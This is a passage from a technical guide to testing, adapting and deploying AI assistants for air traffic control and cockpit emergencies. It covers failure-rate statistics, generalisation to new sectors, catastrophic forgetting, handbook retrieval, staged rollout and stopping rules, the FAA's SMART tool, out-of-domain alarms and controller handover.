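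Testers can also have a program search for failures, as developers of collision avoidance systems do with adaptive stress testing. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the number of failures found is not a failure rate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. An estimate of their risk also has to account for how often each situation occurs on the road and how much the simulator differs from real driving.

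Real flights are useful mainly for checking the simulator. Katz and colleagues report that the team behind ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its models and find faults. Even if all 279 had gone perfectly, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

A supervised assistant does not have to reach one in a billion alone. Srivastava separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm, and a tester can measure each. Suppose 2,995 simulated runs without unsafe advice show that the assistant gives such advice less than once in 1,000 cases. The tester then inserts unsafe advice 299 times, and controllers catch all of it, so they miss less than one in 100. Together these results support a rate of one accepted unsafe clearance in 100,000 cases, with at least 90 per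 cent confidence. Testing the assistant and controllers together to show the same rate would take about 230,000 runs.

The calculation holds only if the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the assistant's own. Controllers who see a bad suggestion every few minutes will also stay more alert than those who have seen none for a month. A fair test would have to spread the errors over many ordinary simulator shifts, which makes collecting 299 of them far more expensive than doing the 2,995 runs without a controller.

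## Making performance consistent across scenarios

Once test results show which scenario families an assistant handles badly, its developer needs a remedy that fits the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The agent learned one route layout or traffic density | Training on varied scenarios |
| The training data lack situations that are common at the new site | Retraining on old and new examples together |
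| The assistant follows common practice instead of the local procedure or handbook | Supplying the local information at run time |
| Two sites or aircraft need conflicting behaviour from one model | Specialist models with a selector |
| An input or action is missing, or the reward favours the wrong behaviour | Redesign, then retraining |

### Training on varied scenarios

Aziz and Wei designed an agent to work in airspace layouts it had not trained on. It controls small aircraft that can hover and normally fly at 60 to 120 knots. Every second, it can raise or lower an aircraft's speed by 5 knots or keep it the same.

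The inputs contain no map positions. For its own aircraft, the agent receives only the current speed and the difference from the desired speed. For every other aircraft, it receives:

- the distance left before a loss of separation and before a near mid-air collision
- the direction, measured from its own heading
- the speed towards or away from it, and the speed across its line of sight
- whether the two have already lost separation

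Rotating the whole sector by 40 degrees changes none of these numbers, so the agent cannot tie a habit to one particular crossing.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, turns the inputs into a speed instruction. It converts each of the other aircraft into a list of 128 numbers, called a token, and adds one token for the agent's own aircraft. It then updates each token with a weighted sum over all of them. In simplified form:

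```
update = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + wₙ·vₙ      with  w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1
```

Each v carries the information from one token, and the network calculates the weights w from the tokens, so an aircraft on a collision course can get a larger weight than one flying away. The sum works for any number of aircraft and needs no padding. The network produces the instruction from the own-aircraft token once that token includes information from the others.

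The reward also depends only on speeds, times and distances between aircraft:

```
no conflict predicted    + α₁ · (closeness to the desired speed, 0 to 1)
conflict predicted       − α₂ · (how soon separation will be lost, 0 to 1)
separation lost          a further − α₃ · (closeness of the nearest aircraft, 0 to 1)
near mid-air collision   − 100
```

For training, Aziz and Wei simulated two routes in a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. They drew the angle between the routes at random from 0 to 180 degrees and varied the number of aircraft, their spacing and their desired speeds. Training covered about 75 days of simulated traffic. They then ran the agent on three new layouts and compared it with an older design that uses attention without a full transformer. The table shows averages per episode for the version with one transformer layer.

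| Layout | Aircraft | Desired speed | Near mid-air collisions, transformer / older design | Seconds in loss of separation, transformer / older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: two routes, random angle | 1–20 | 60–120 knots | 0.005 / 0.081 | 1,016 / 2,191 |
| Three routes merging | 1–20 | 110 knots | 0.001 / 0.005 | 30 / 225 |
| A merge, then a four-way crossing | 1–20 | 110 knots | 0.000 / 0.010 | 97 / 556 |
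| Unstructured: random routes with one bend | 1–10 | 60–120 knots | 0.003 / 0.012 | 1,569 / 1,486 |

Over 1,000 episodes, the transformer averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions and the older design averaged 0.027. Both averages include the training layout. The time in loss of separation is a total for all pairs of aircraft, so 1,569 seconds could mean that two pairs were too close for about 13 minutes each. On the unstructured layout, the older design did slightly better on this measure, but the results varied so much between episodes that the difference could be due to chance.

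The 30 and 97 seconds on the two structured layouts probably reflect easier layouts rather than excellent generalisation. The figure on the training layout was 1,016 seconds, and an agent should not do ten times better in unfamiliar airspace. Every aircraft in the structured layouts had the same desired speed, so aircraft seldom had to slow down behind slower ones. In training, a 120-knot aircraft could follow one that preferred 60 knots.

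The number of aircraft also differs between layouts, which makes the unstructured result look better than it should. With seven to ten aircraft on the unstructured layout, the agent spent 3,626 seconds in loss of separation. With six to ten aircraft on the training layout, which had the same mix of speeds, it spent 1,120 seconds. This threefold increase is the fairest estimate of how much worse the agent performed in unfamiliar airspace, though the random routes may also be harder for any agent.

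The inputs may be part of the cause, along with the limit to speed changes. They include the other aircraft's current direction but not its route, so the agent cannot tell when that aircraft is about to turn at a bend. Leaving out map positions prevents the agent from memorising a sector but also removes useful information. A developer could restore this information in relative form, as the distance to the other aircraft's next turn and its direction after the turn.

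Aziz and Wei did not train an agent on a single layout for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much the varied training contributed. The relative inputs, the transformer and the reward could each explain part of the result. To separate the effects of varied training and relative inputs, a developer could train four agents, one for each combination of single or multiple layouts and relative or absolute positions, and test them all on the same new layouts with the same traffic. The agents also controlled aircraft that, unlike airliners, can stop in mid-air, so none of these figures carries over to an en route sector.

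A larger network with three layers performed worse than the older design, averaging 0.037 near mid-air collisions. Aziz and Wei suggest that it needed more training, or that it learned to favor the steady reward for flying at the desired speed over safety.

Developers can also reduce overfitting after training. Guo and colleagues added a module to their agent from sector A. It makes five copies of the inputs, adds small random errors to each, and runs each copy through the network five times, switching off a random fifth of the units in two of the network's layers each time. The module picks an action for each copy and issues the action picked most often. This will probably filter out a reaction that depends on one exact position.

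In heavy traffic in sector C, where the agent had done worst, the module raised the average from 18.80 to 29.20 aircraft out of 30. In sector D the average rose only from 20.87 to 24.40. At the training density, one of the module's two parts (either the noisy inputs or the switched-off units) always did better alone than both together, so the best combination isn't obvious in advance. The module is easy to try because it needs no retraining, but in most of the tests several aircraft still failed to get through.

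Agents trained in varied simulations have also flown on real aircraft. Aerospace America describes Have Remy, a US Air Force project that trained agents to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and flew them on a modified F-16 in 2025. The project aimed to show that the skill transfers to a real aircraft.

### Retraining without losing old skills

If the new site has situations missing from the training data, the developer usually retrains the model on examples of them. This can cause catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), neural networks tend to lose earlier knowledge quickly and drastically when they learn something new.

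A rule with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how this happens. Suppose an agent acts when two aircraft are this many nautical miles apart:

```
distance = a + b·x        x = 0 for a 90° crossing, 1 for a 30° crossing
```

The agent acts at a miles when routes cross at 90 degrees and at a + b miles when they cross at 30 degrees. All routes in its first sector cross at 90 degrees. Training sets a to 20, which gives 80 seconds of warning before a loss of separation, and leaves b at 0. The second sector has only 30-degree crossings, where 10.5 miles gives the same warning, so 20 miles is 9.5 miles too far. Standard training corrects a and b equally because both contribute equally to the error. It lowers a to 15.25 and b to −4.75, which makes the rule exactly right in the second sector. But in the first sector the agent now acts at 15.25 miles, only 54 seconds before a loss of separation.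 That is too late if the pilot's response and the turn take 70 seconds, and no test in the second sector would reveal the problem.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) groups the defences into three families, and each of them works in this example:

- **Replaying old examples.** With both kinds of crossing in the training data, a stays at 20 and b falls to −9.5, which is right in both sectors.
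- **Penalising changes to important parameters.** If changing a is costly, training makes the correction through b.
- **Adding new capacity.** The developer freezes a, treats b as a new part for the new sector, and trains only b.

Developers can't identify which of a network's millions of weights hold the rule for right-angle crossings, so replay is the natural choice for an agent that trains in a simulator, which can generate as much of the old sector's traffic as they want. Developers who build an assistant on someone else's language model usually don't have the original training data, so freezing the model and training a small added module is safer. But if that module learns one task after another, it forgets earlier tasks. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) calls this forgetting inevitable in that setup and proposes sending each task to its own part of the model.

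It is hard to predict how much a given model will forget. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports that an image detector kept nearly all its performance on everyday objects after retraining on fruit, without any of these defences. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2026) used small route-finding tasks and found no significant evidence that the similarity between tasks by itself determines how much an agent forgets. The agents stored their values in tables instead of neural networks, so the result may not hold for larger systems, but it gives no reason to skip the tests when a new sector resembles earlier ones.

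Forgetting is an unwanted side effect of an AI system learning a new task, and developers can measure and limit it. *The Gold and the Failed Results of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Holley, Miller and Halawi, 2026) instead describes forgetting as something a system must do to learn a new task, and says it "would not be an acceptable process for aviation".

A regression test repeats the old tests after every retraining. The developer has to read the results separately for each scenario family, because the average can rise while one family gets worse. Suppose retraining raises success in the new sector from 60 to 95 per cent and lowers it in the old one from 99 to 97. The average rises from 79.5 to 96 per cent, but failures in the old sector triple. The test also needs held-out scenarios rather than the ones the developer replays in training.

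### Supplying the handbook at run time

A model's knowledge of a handbook from training can be out of date, as can its knowledge of local procedures. The Piper Seminole handbook that Yuan and colleagues used for their simulated cockpit dates from 1995 and includes revisions up to 2002. A model may have been trained on any version of this handbook or on none.

Retrieval finds the relevant passage when the question arises and adds it to the model's prompt. LeRAAT, the Stanford prototype by Schlichting and colleagues, does this in four steps:

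1. A program splits the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages.
2. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the system converts that text in the same way and finds the ten closest passages.
4. A language model receives these passages with the flight data, the weather and the nearby airports, and writes the advice.

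A developer can adapt LeRAAT to another aircraft type by swapping its documents. Schlichting and colleagues demonstrated it only on the Airbus A320neo, so they haven't shown how well it performs after a swap. Three professional pilots flew two scenarios, a suspected fuel leak and the failure of two hydraulic pumps on final approach. Those who followed the advice finished sooner, but three pilots are too few to draw conclusions from, and the researchers did not report how often the advice was right. The pilots also asked for runway directions and notices of temporary changes, which aircraft manuals don't contain.

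Retrieval can fail before the language model writes anything. Ha, Islam and Nanda (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a search system for the Cessna 172 maintenance manual. The right page was among the first five results for 93.37 per cent of their test questions, so the system missed it about once in 15 questions. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) notes that many wrong answers from such systems come from missing or inadequate retrieval rather than mistakes in writing the answer. Questions that combine several sources, or depend on whether a rule is still in force, are especially difficult.

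The system by Ha and colleagues took about 17 seconds to search and answer. That delay hardly matters to a technician in a hangar, but if an engine fails just after take-off, the Cessna handbook requires pilots to act from memory, and the answer would come too late to help with the first steps.

The search may also find a passage about the wrong aircraft. In the MIT trial by Arnold and colleagues, the chatbot could search instructional videos from YouTube as well as the aircraft's manuals. The videos probably deal mostly with ordinary training aircraft. The researchers attribute the wrong flap setting to the model's own general knowledge, but the videos may have reinforced the error. *Hand by Hand* (2025) describes a flight-training assistant that separates basic flight knowledge, aircraft-type knowledge and mission procedures to reduce search errors. For emergencies, it seems better for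 the assistant to search only the handbook of the aircraft it is installed in.

Some current models accept about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, enough for the G36's entire 419-page handbook. Giving the model the whole handbook removes the search step, which can miss relevant pages. The model still has to pick out the right procedure and follow it.

Showing a language model the procedure might not be enough to make it follow every step. Of the steps GPT-5.6-sol left out in one run of a task in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it carried out 88 per cent in another run of the same task. An ordinary program can keep the checklist, tick off each step only when the switch has moved, and keep the procedure open until every step is done. The language model then has to identify the emergency and explain what is happening, but no longer has to track progress through a list of twenty switches.

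A tester should score these stages separately, measuring how often the right page reaches the model and how often the assistant completes the procedure once it has that page. With only an overall score, the developer can't tell which part to repair. Comparing the answer's wording with a reference answer, as Ha and colleagues did, is also risky for procedures, because "flaps up" and "flaps 10 degrees" are worded similarly but have opposite consequences.

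Retrieval and retraining can be combined. *AviationLLM* (2025) reports that a model answered aviation theory questions better with extra training in the subject and the ability to look things up. It seems sensible to use training for stable knowledge and documents for information that changes.

### Planning from the sector's own rules

An air traffic control agent can also receive local information as data. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, an agent that plans ahead with rules instead of a learned policy and takes the sector's routes, levels and agreed exit conditions as input. Mallard works only in "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side.

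Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other on the same route at the same level. Mallard first gives every aircraft in the sector its most efficient plan and simulates the next hour, which reveals the conflict. It then classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement (four possibilities), relative heading (three) and relative speed (three). Each of the 36 resulting classes has a ranked list of solutions that draws on controllers' expertise. For this conflict, the first choice is to move each aircraft to the lane on its own left. The lanes are 7 miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them.

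Before issuing an instruction, Mallard simulates the whole sector again with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft continued on its last clearance for 15 minutes, the weakness that made Hawk and Falcon fail on safety. If the lane change creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that conflict too, up to three changes deep, before going back to try the next solution on the list. When nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to free levels and alerts the controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

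A developer would move Mallard to another sector of the same kind by supplying new routes, levels and exit conditions. This avoids retraining, which can make a neural network perform worse on sectors it already handled. Controllers can also inspect the reason for each instruction, and a wrong lane in the data is easier to find than a learned error in a neural network.

Mallard has clear limits. It assumes that aircraft stay on fixed routes, so if storms force them off, control returns to people or another tool. It handles conflicts in pairs and may not cope with a dense cluster of aircraft. Any error in the simulator carries over directly into its plans. Its list of solutions reflects the views of UK controllers and so may not apply elsewhere, and the researchers want to learn how much preferences vary between sectors.

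Speed could also be a problem. Mallard is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, but BluebirdDT usually takes 72 seconds to simulate one hour. Mallard would need a faster simulation, and the researchers plan to test several solutions in parallel. So far they have only walked controllers through Mallard's logic and run it on a small number of training exercises, so its ability to move between sectors is promising but not yet demonstrated.

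### One general assistant or several specialists

A developer can build a specialist model for each sector, aircraft or emergency instead of making one model fit every scenario. A program called a selector then decides which model handles each case.

The best argument for specialists is that improving the model for sector B leaves the model for sector A unchanged. Each specialist also has a narrower set of conditions to learn. Yuan and colleagues tested general models, but their results give an idea of the possible gain. A perfect selector that sent each emergency family to the better of GPT-5.6-sol and gemini-3.5-flash would have succeeded in 80.8 per cent of runs, against 72.6 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol alone. One that chose among all 12 models would have reached 83.6 per cent. These figures, calculated from the results for each family, are somewhat too high because the same scores were used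 to choose the models and to measure their success. Runs with electrical fires in the Cessna would still have succeeded only 47 per cent of the time, because no model did better.

A general assistant has the advantage in situations that are rare at each site. If ten sectors each have 20 head-on conflicts in their training data, a general model can learn from all 200 and each specialist from only 20. The general model also has something to offer an eleventh sector, for which no specialist exists. And it needs no selector, which matters because a specialist can do very badly outside its own field. Suppose specialists succeed in 99 per cent of their own cases and 60 per cent of the others, while a general model succeeds in 97 per cent. If the selector is right with probability s, the specialists come out ahead when

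```
99·s + 60·(1 − s) > 97      so      s > 94.9%
```

How hard this is depends on what the selector has to recognise. The aircraft type and sector are known in advance, so a lookup table is enough for those. The type of emergency is much less certain, and a selector that mistakes a propeller overspeed for an engine failure would call up a procedure that shuts down a working engine.

Suppose there are twelve scenario families and each needs 300 clean runs. A general model and a set of twelve specialists both need 3,600 runs at the start. After a change to one specialist, the developer repeats 300 runs, whereas any change to the general model requires all 3,600 again. But the specialists also need tests of the selector and of every handover between models. If any specialist can hand over to any other, there are 66 pairs, which need 19,800 runs at 300 per pair. Specialists therefore reduce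 testing only if few pairs can hand over to each other.

The strongest objection to splitting by traffic density is the risk of errors at the boundary. Suppose one model handles up to 10 aircraft and another handles more. As aircraft enter and leave, the count may go from 10 to 11 and back within two minutes. The first model tells an aircraft to slow down and pass behind another, the second tells it to speed up and pass in front, and then the first tells it to slow down again. Each instruction could be safe if the aircraft kept following it. The selector should therefore leave a conflict with the model that started on it until the aircraft have passed each other. Mallard applies a similar rule to its own plans so that it doesn't reverse a lane change too early.

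Combined sectors cause a milder version of the same trouble, because specialists for three base sectors have no clear successor when the three merge.

For most assistants, a general model with local documents or sector data seems the better starting point, since it uses all the training data and avoids most handovers. Specialist models make sense where the selector can be a lookup table and the required behaviours conflict. Aircraft type often meets both conditions.

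### Choosing a remedy for a second aircraft type

Suppose a flying school has a cockpit assistant for its Cessna 172S. It runs on a language model that searches a collection of documents. The school buys a Piper Seminole, adds its handbook to the collection and tests engine fires in a simulator. The assistant succeeds in 29 of 30 runs on the Cessna and in 6 of 30 on the Piper. (The figures in this example are invented.)

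The developer should first check that the assistant can do the job at all. If the software still has the Cessna's single fuel selector and no propeller control, no document or training will fix the problem. In this case, all the controls are present.

In most of the failed runs the assistant closed the cowl flap on the burning engine, the same departure from the Piper handbook that Yuan and colleagues saw in several models. But the logs show that in many runs the search had also returned the Cessna's page on engine fires. The developer therefore repeats the 30 runs with more and more help:

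| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Assistant as installed | 6 of 30 |
| Search limited to the Piper handbook | 15 of 30 |
| Correct pages supplied by hand | 24 of 30 |
| Correct pages, and a program that tracks the checklist | 29 of 30 |

Limiting the search makes nine more runs succeed. Supplying the pages by hand adds another nine, so the search still often misses the right page. Since the handbook has a limited number of emergency procedures, the developer can replace the search with an index that links each emergency to its pages, and a pilot can check every link. Five of the remaining runs failed because the assistant skipped steps. The checklist program seems to fix that, but the difference between 24 and 29 successes out of 30 could still be due to chance, and the developer needs more runs to be sure.

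Retraining would be a poor first choice because the school has few Piper examples, the model could get worse at Cessna procedures, and the next handbook revision would require retraining again. The school also doesn't need a second model, because the same one succeeds on both aircraft when it has the right pages. The school only has to select the right handbook, which the aircraft's registration determines.

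If the assistant had kept closing the cowl flap even when given the correct page, the developer could instead make the checklist program block that setting, or freeze the main model and train a small module on Piper procedures.

In the Piper, unlike the Cessna, there is a danger of shutting down the wrong engine. This is far worse than setting a cowl flap wrongly, so the assistant should ask the pilot to confirm which engine is on fire before anyone cuts off its fuel. The developer then has to test that question too, including with a pilot who answers late or names the wrong side.

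Before either aircraft flies with the assistant, the developer repeats the Cessna tests, because both types now use the new index and checklist program. Deliberately loading the Cessna handbook in the Piper is another useful test. If the assistant gives confident advice instead of reporting the mismatch, the software needs a check that the handbook matches the aircraft's registration.

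## Introducing the assistant at a new site and monitoring it

An assistant that has passed its tests in a simulator has never worked with a new site's live data or staff. In the earlier example of two neighbouring sectors, the developer would first extend the operational design domain (ODD) to cover the second sector's busier traffic and head-on encounters, and the assistant would have to pass the new tests. The second unit could then bring it into use in stages.

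| Stage | What the unit does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain check | Compares a full year of its traffic with the ODD and asks controllers what is missing | Conditions that nobody has tested |
| Local scenarios | Runs the assistant in a simulator with the unit's own routes and transfer agreements | Failures caused by local airspace and procedures |
| Silent running | Feeds the assistant live data and records its advice without showing it to anyone | Late or wrong data, and results on the real mix of traffic |
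| Limited use | Shows the advice to a few trained controllers under set conditions | How people use the advice |
| Wider use | Lifts one restriction at a time | Problems that need heavier traffic or rarer conditions |

Silent running is safe because the assistant's advice never affects the traffic, but this also makes the results hard to score. The controller resolves the conflict another way, so nobody sees what the assistant's solution would have done. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, so the assistant's answer can differ from the controller's without being wrong. To compare them, the unit can copy the traffic into a simulator at the moment of the advice, carry out the advice there, and have controllers judge the two solutions without knowing which is which.

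A month of silent running also contains few rare cases. At 20 conflicts a day, the unit collects 600. If the assistant handles all of them safely, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.5 per cent. But if one conflict in ten is head-on, handling all 60 of those safely doesn't rule out a 4 per cent failure rate for head-on conflicts. The simulated runs therefore still have to provide most of the evidence for each scenario family.

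Most units would probably begin with limited use in quiet hours, when controllers have time to check each suggestion. This is sensible, but good results at night are weak evidence of how the assistant will perform in the afternoon peak, as the sector A agent's results in sector C showed. The unit should raise the permitted traffic level in steps and review the results before each increase.

### Conditions for stopping

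The unit should write down its stopping conditions before any controller sees the assistant's advice. Suppose the tests support a rate of at most one unsafe suggestion in 1,000. At that rate, 600 suggestions a month would include an average of 0.6 unsafe ones. Two or more would occur in about 12 per cent of months, and three or more in about 2 per cent. The unit could investigate after two unsafe suggestions in a month and suspend the assistant after three.

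This rule is slow to catch a bad assistant. One that is five times worse than claimed would trigger a suspension in only 58 per cent of months. Some events should therefore trigger an immediate suspension, such as an unsafe suggestion that a controller accepted, or advice based on a radar feed that had frozen. The count also depends on someone noticing the unsafe suggestions, so a program should replay all the advice afterwards, including advice that controllers ignored.

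The shift supervisor needs the authority to switch the assistant off without asking the developer. Controllers also need regular practice working without it, or the unit may hesitate to switch it off when necessary.

### What carries over from the first site

A failure at one site is a better guide to how the assistant will perform at another than a success is. If the assistant ignored a late pilot response in the first sector, the second unit should expect the same fault until someone shows otherwise.

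| Evidence from the first site | Use at the second site |
|---|---|
| Checks that rotating a scenario or reordering the aircraft leaves the advice unchanged | Reusable for the same version of the software |
| Success rates by scenario family | A guide to where to look first, and no substitute for local runs |
| Accuracy of the simulated aircraft | Partly reusable, but the unit must check local routes, loads and airline procedures |
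| Controllers' workload and acceptance | Mostly not reusable, because the staff, displays and habits differ |
| Reliability of the live data | Not reusable if the second site has different radar feeds or flight plan systems |

The two sites' runs can be added together only if both sectors have the same failure rate, which is what the unit is trying to find out. For example, if a family has 270 clean runs from the first sector and 30 from the second, the combined 300 would rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, but the 30 local runs alone rule out only a rate above about 10 per cent. Simulated runs take little effort, so the unit may as well do all 300 at the new site. Reusing results from the first site saves more work where people have to judge them.

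### SMART

In autumn 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI planning tool called SMART, first around Washington, D.C., and then nationally. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict traffic flows and find problems before flights depart. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that it combines about 200 data streams and that FAA staff must review its recommendations.

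SMART works hours or days ahead and doesn't keep individual aircraft apart. A bad recommendation from SMART is less dangerous than a bad clearance because people have more time to catch it. But it could still send too many flights into one sector and leave a controller to manage them.

The FAA awarded the developer, Air Space Intelligence, a 12-year contract worth $875 million in June. The company's existing tool, Flyways AI, helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines compare routes, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). That experience is useful, but an airline's dispatchers plan for their own flights, while the FAA has to balance the demands of every airline.

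The early plans were cautious. Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* described a first deployment limited to en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. According to Broderick in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, the FAA would then expand the deployment as it validated the process. Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" a week before the launch.

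SMART went into use around Washington on 21 September. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for its suspension the same day (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). According to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later eased some of his worries. Beyer still joined more than two dozen lawmakers in a 9 October letter asking for a pause (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

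The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, which left no time for training. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. Their questions would be useful to any unit that introduces an assistant:

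- Did the FAA complete a safety risk assessment, and did it skip any review steps to meet the launch date?
- How does SMART perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Can staff override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and who records the override?
- Which measures will decide whether the trial period is a success?

The lawmakers also asked whether the department had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. White House budget office guidance puts AI used in traffic control systems in that class. High-impact AI requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training.

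Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). His department added that the tool does not actively manage aircraft in flight. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, had already explained the software in an NPR interview (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). The department's reply fairly answers the fear that software would direct aircraft, but it doesn't address how often the recommendations are wrong or how the FAA prepared its staff.

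On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route control centres. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before national use, and this was day 50. The FAA said that day that in the first weeks, staff using SMART had found better routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

These savings are encouraging but are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone perfectly, they would only rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.7 per cent. The figures don't include the recommendations that staff rejected. The period also included no midwinter snow or summer thunderstorms, although Shepardson reports that the first planned use was to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather. Snow in Chicago or storms over Texas may require different decisions from an autumn day in Washington.

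Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that SMART was properly validated before the expansion. The FAA may have tested SMART well without releasing the results, but outsiders can't judge the tests without seeing them. The lawmakers also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are accurate, the FAA risks losing its best source of information on local problems. The lawmakers asked for an answer by 30 November.

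Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a cause, even a partial one, because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

SMART now covers every en route centre, so the remaining expansion is mainly in what it does. Shepardson reports plans to use it to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure. In September, the FAA expected full implementation at airports nationwide by 2028 (Chemello, 2026, *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC*).

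### Detecting conditions outside the domain

Once in use, an assistant needs a way to detect situations it wasn't designed for. A range check compares each measured parameter with the ODD. It is easy to build and explain, and it can include linked limits, such as a stricter limit on climbing aircraft when the sector is busy. It can't respond to anything that nobody measures, such as a closed military area missing from the table.

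Novelty detection measures how unusual the whole situation is compared with the training data. For two parameters, one common measure (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is:

```
D² = (z₁² − 2·r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)
```

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two parameters from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the parameters are the number of aircraft and the number of radio calls per minute, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is 2.5. If the number of aircraft is the same but the number of calls is 1.5 standard deviations below average, D² is 22.5. For normally distributed data, D² exceeds 9.2 in only 1 per cent of situations, so the second case raises an alarm. Checking the range of each parameter separately would accept both cases, even though a busy sector with few radio calls may have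 a failed frequency.

A situation can also look normal but need a different answer. If the two units changed their transfer level yesterday, the traffic may look the same as last week's, so the novelty score will stay low while the assistant gives outdated advice.

The third method is to train several models separately and raise an alarm when their answers differ. Disagreement can reveal situations in which the training data did not determine the right answer. But models with the same gaps can make the same mistake. In the cockpit tests by Yuan and colleagues, several language models gave the same wrong reason for opening the vents during an electrical fire. Models can also disagree harmlessly, as when one turns an aircraft left, another turns it right, and both turns are safe. It is better to compare the aircraft separation that each answer produces in simulation.

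| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Known parameters outside their limits | Unmeasured conditions, plausible but wrong data, unusual combinations without a written limit |
| Novelty detection | Unusual combinations of measured values | Familiar-looking situations that need a new answer |
| Disagreement between models | Cases that the training data left open | Mistakes that all the models share |

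False alarms limit how sensitive these checks can be. Suppose a check runs every minute for 16 hours a day, and conditions are outside the domain for 2 of those 960 minutes. If the check catches 95 per cent of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones, it produces about 1.9 true alarms and 9.6 false ones a day. Only about one in six would be real, and controllers would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

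The developer could require two alarms in a row, which removes many brief false alarms but adds a minute's delay. Two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots each close by 16 nautical miles in that minute. For fast-developing conflicts, a less sensitive check that acts at once may be safer. The unit can measure the false alarm rate during silent running, before the alarms reach anyone.

### Handover and trust

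When an alarm is real, a controller has to take over work that the assistant was doing or planning. Suppose three conflicts are open, each three minutes from a loss of separation. The controller needs 30 seconds to understand each one and 10 seconds to give the instruction, so the last instruction ends after two minutes. If the pilot's response and the turn take another 70 seconds, the third aircraft finishes its turn 10 seconds too late, so three minutes' warning is enough for only two such conflicts.

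The handover therefore has to start early enough for the controller to take on the whole workload, and it has to show the most urgent conflict first. The controller needs to know which instructions the pilots have already received, what the assistant had planned next, why it stopped and whether any of its functions still work. The controller has much more time if each clearance already ensured separation, the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet.

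Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. This breadth is useful for the handover problem, because a clear display is not enough if too few controllers are on shift or the unit has never practised a takeover. The complaints about SMART were also largely about readiness, since staff can't check a recommendation well if they first heard about the tool a few days earlier.

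Good performance makes a later failure harder to catch. If the assistant makes 20 suggestions a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, the unit sees an unsafe suggestion about every 50 days. A controller who handles a fifth of the suggestions sees one about every 250 days. After a year of this, the controller may understandably accept the advice after a quick glance. If part of the airspace then closes and one suggestion in ten becomes unsafe, a hundred times the earlier rate, a controller with this habit will still only glance at the advice before accepting it.

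The same can happen between sites. Controllers who hear that the assistant worked well at a neighboring site may check it less from the first day, when there is the least local evidence of how well it works. Trust can also fall too far, as it apparently did among the pilots who stopped using the chatbot in the MIT take-off trial.

A single success rate on the display would encourage both mistakes. The unit could instead show the assistant's record for the current kind of conflict, such as "few local tests with closed airspace". When there have been few tests, it could ask controllers to form their own plan before they see the advice. The unit could also include occasional unsafe suggestions in simulator shifts to check whether controllers still catch them.

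### What to test again after a change

The evidence for an assistant applies to one version at one site under known conditions, and all of these change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New route or sector boundary | Domain check, simulator check on the new route, all local scenarios whose traffic it affects, a short silent run |
| New aircraft type in a controller's sector | Check of the simulated aircraft's performance, scenarios that include the type |
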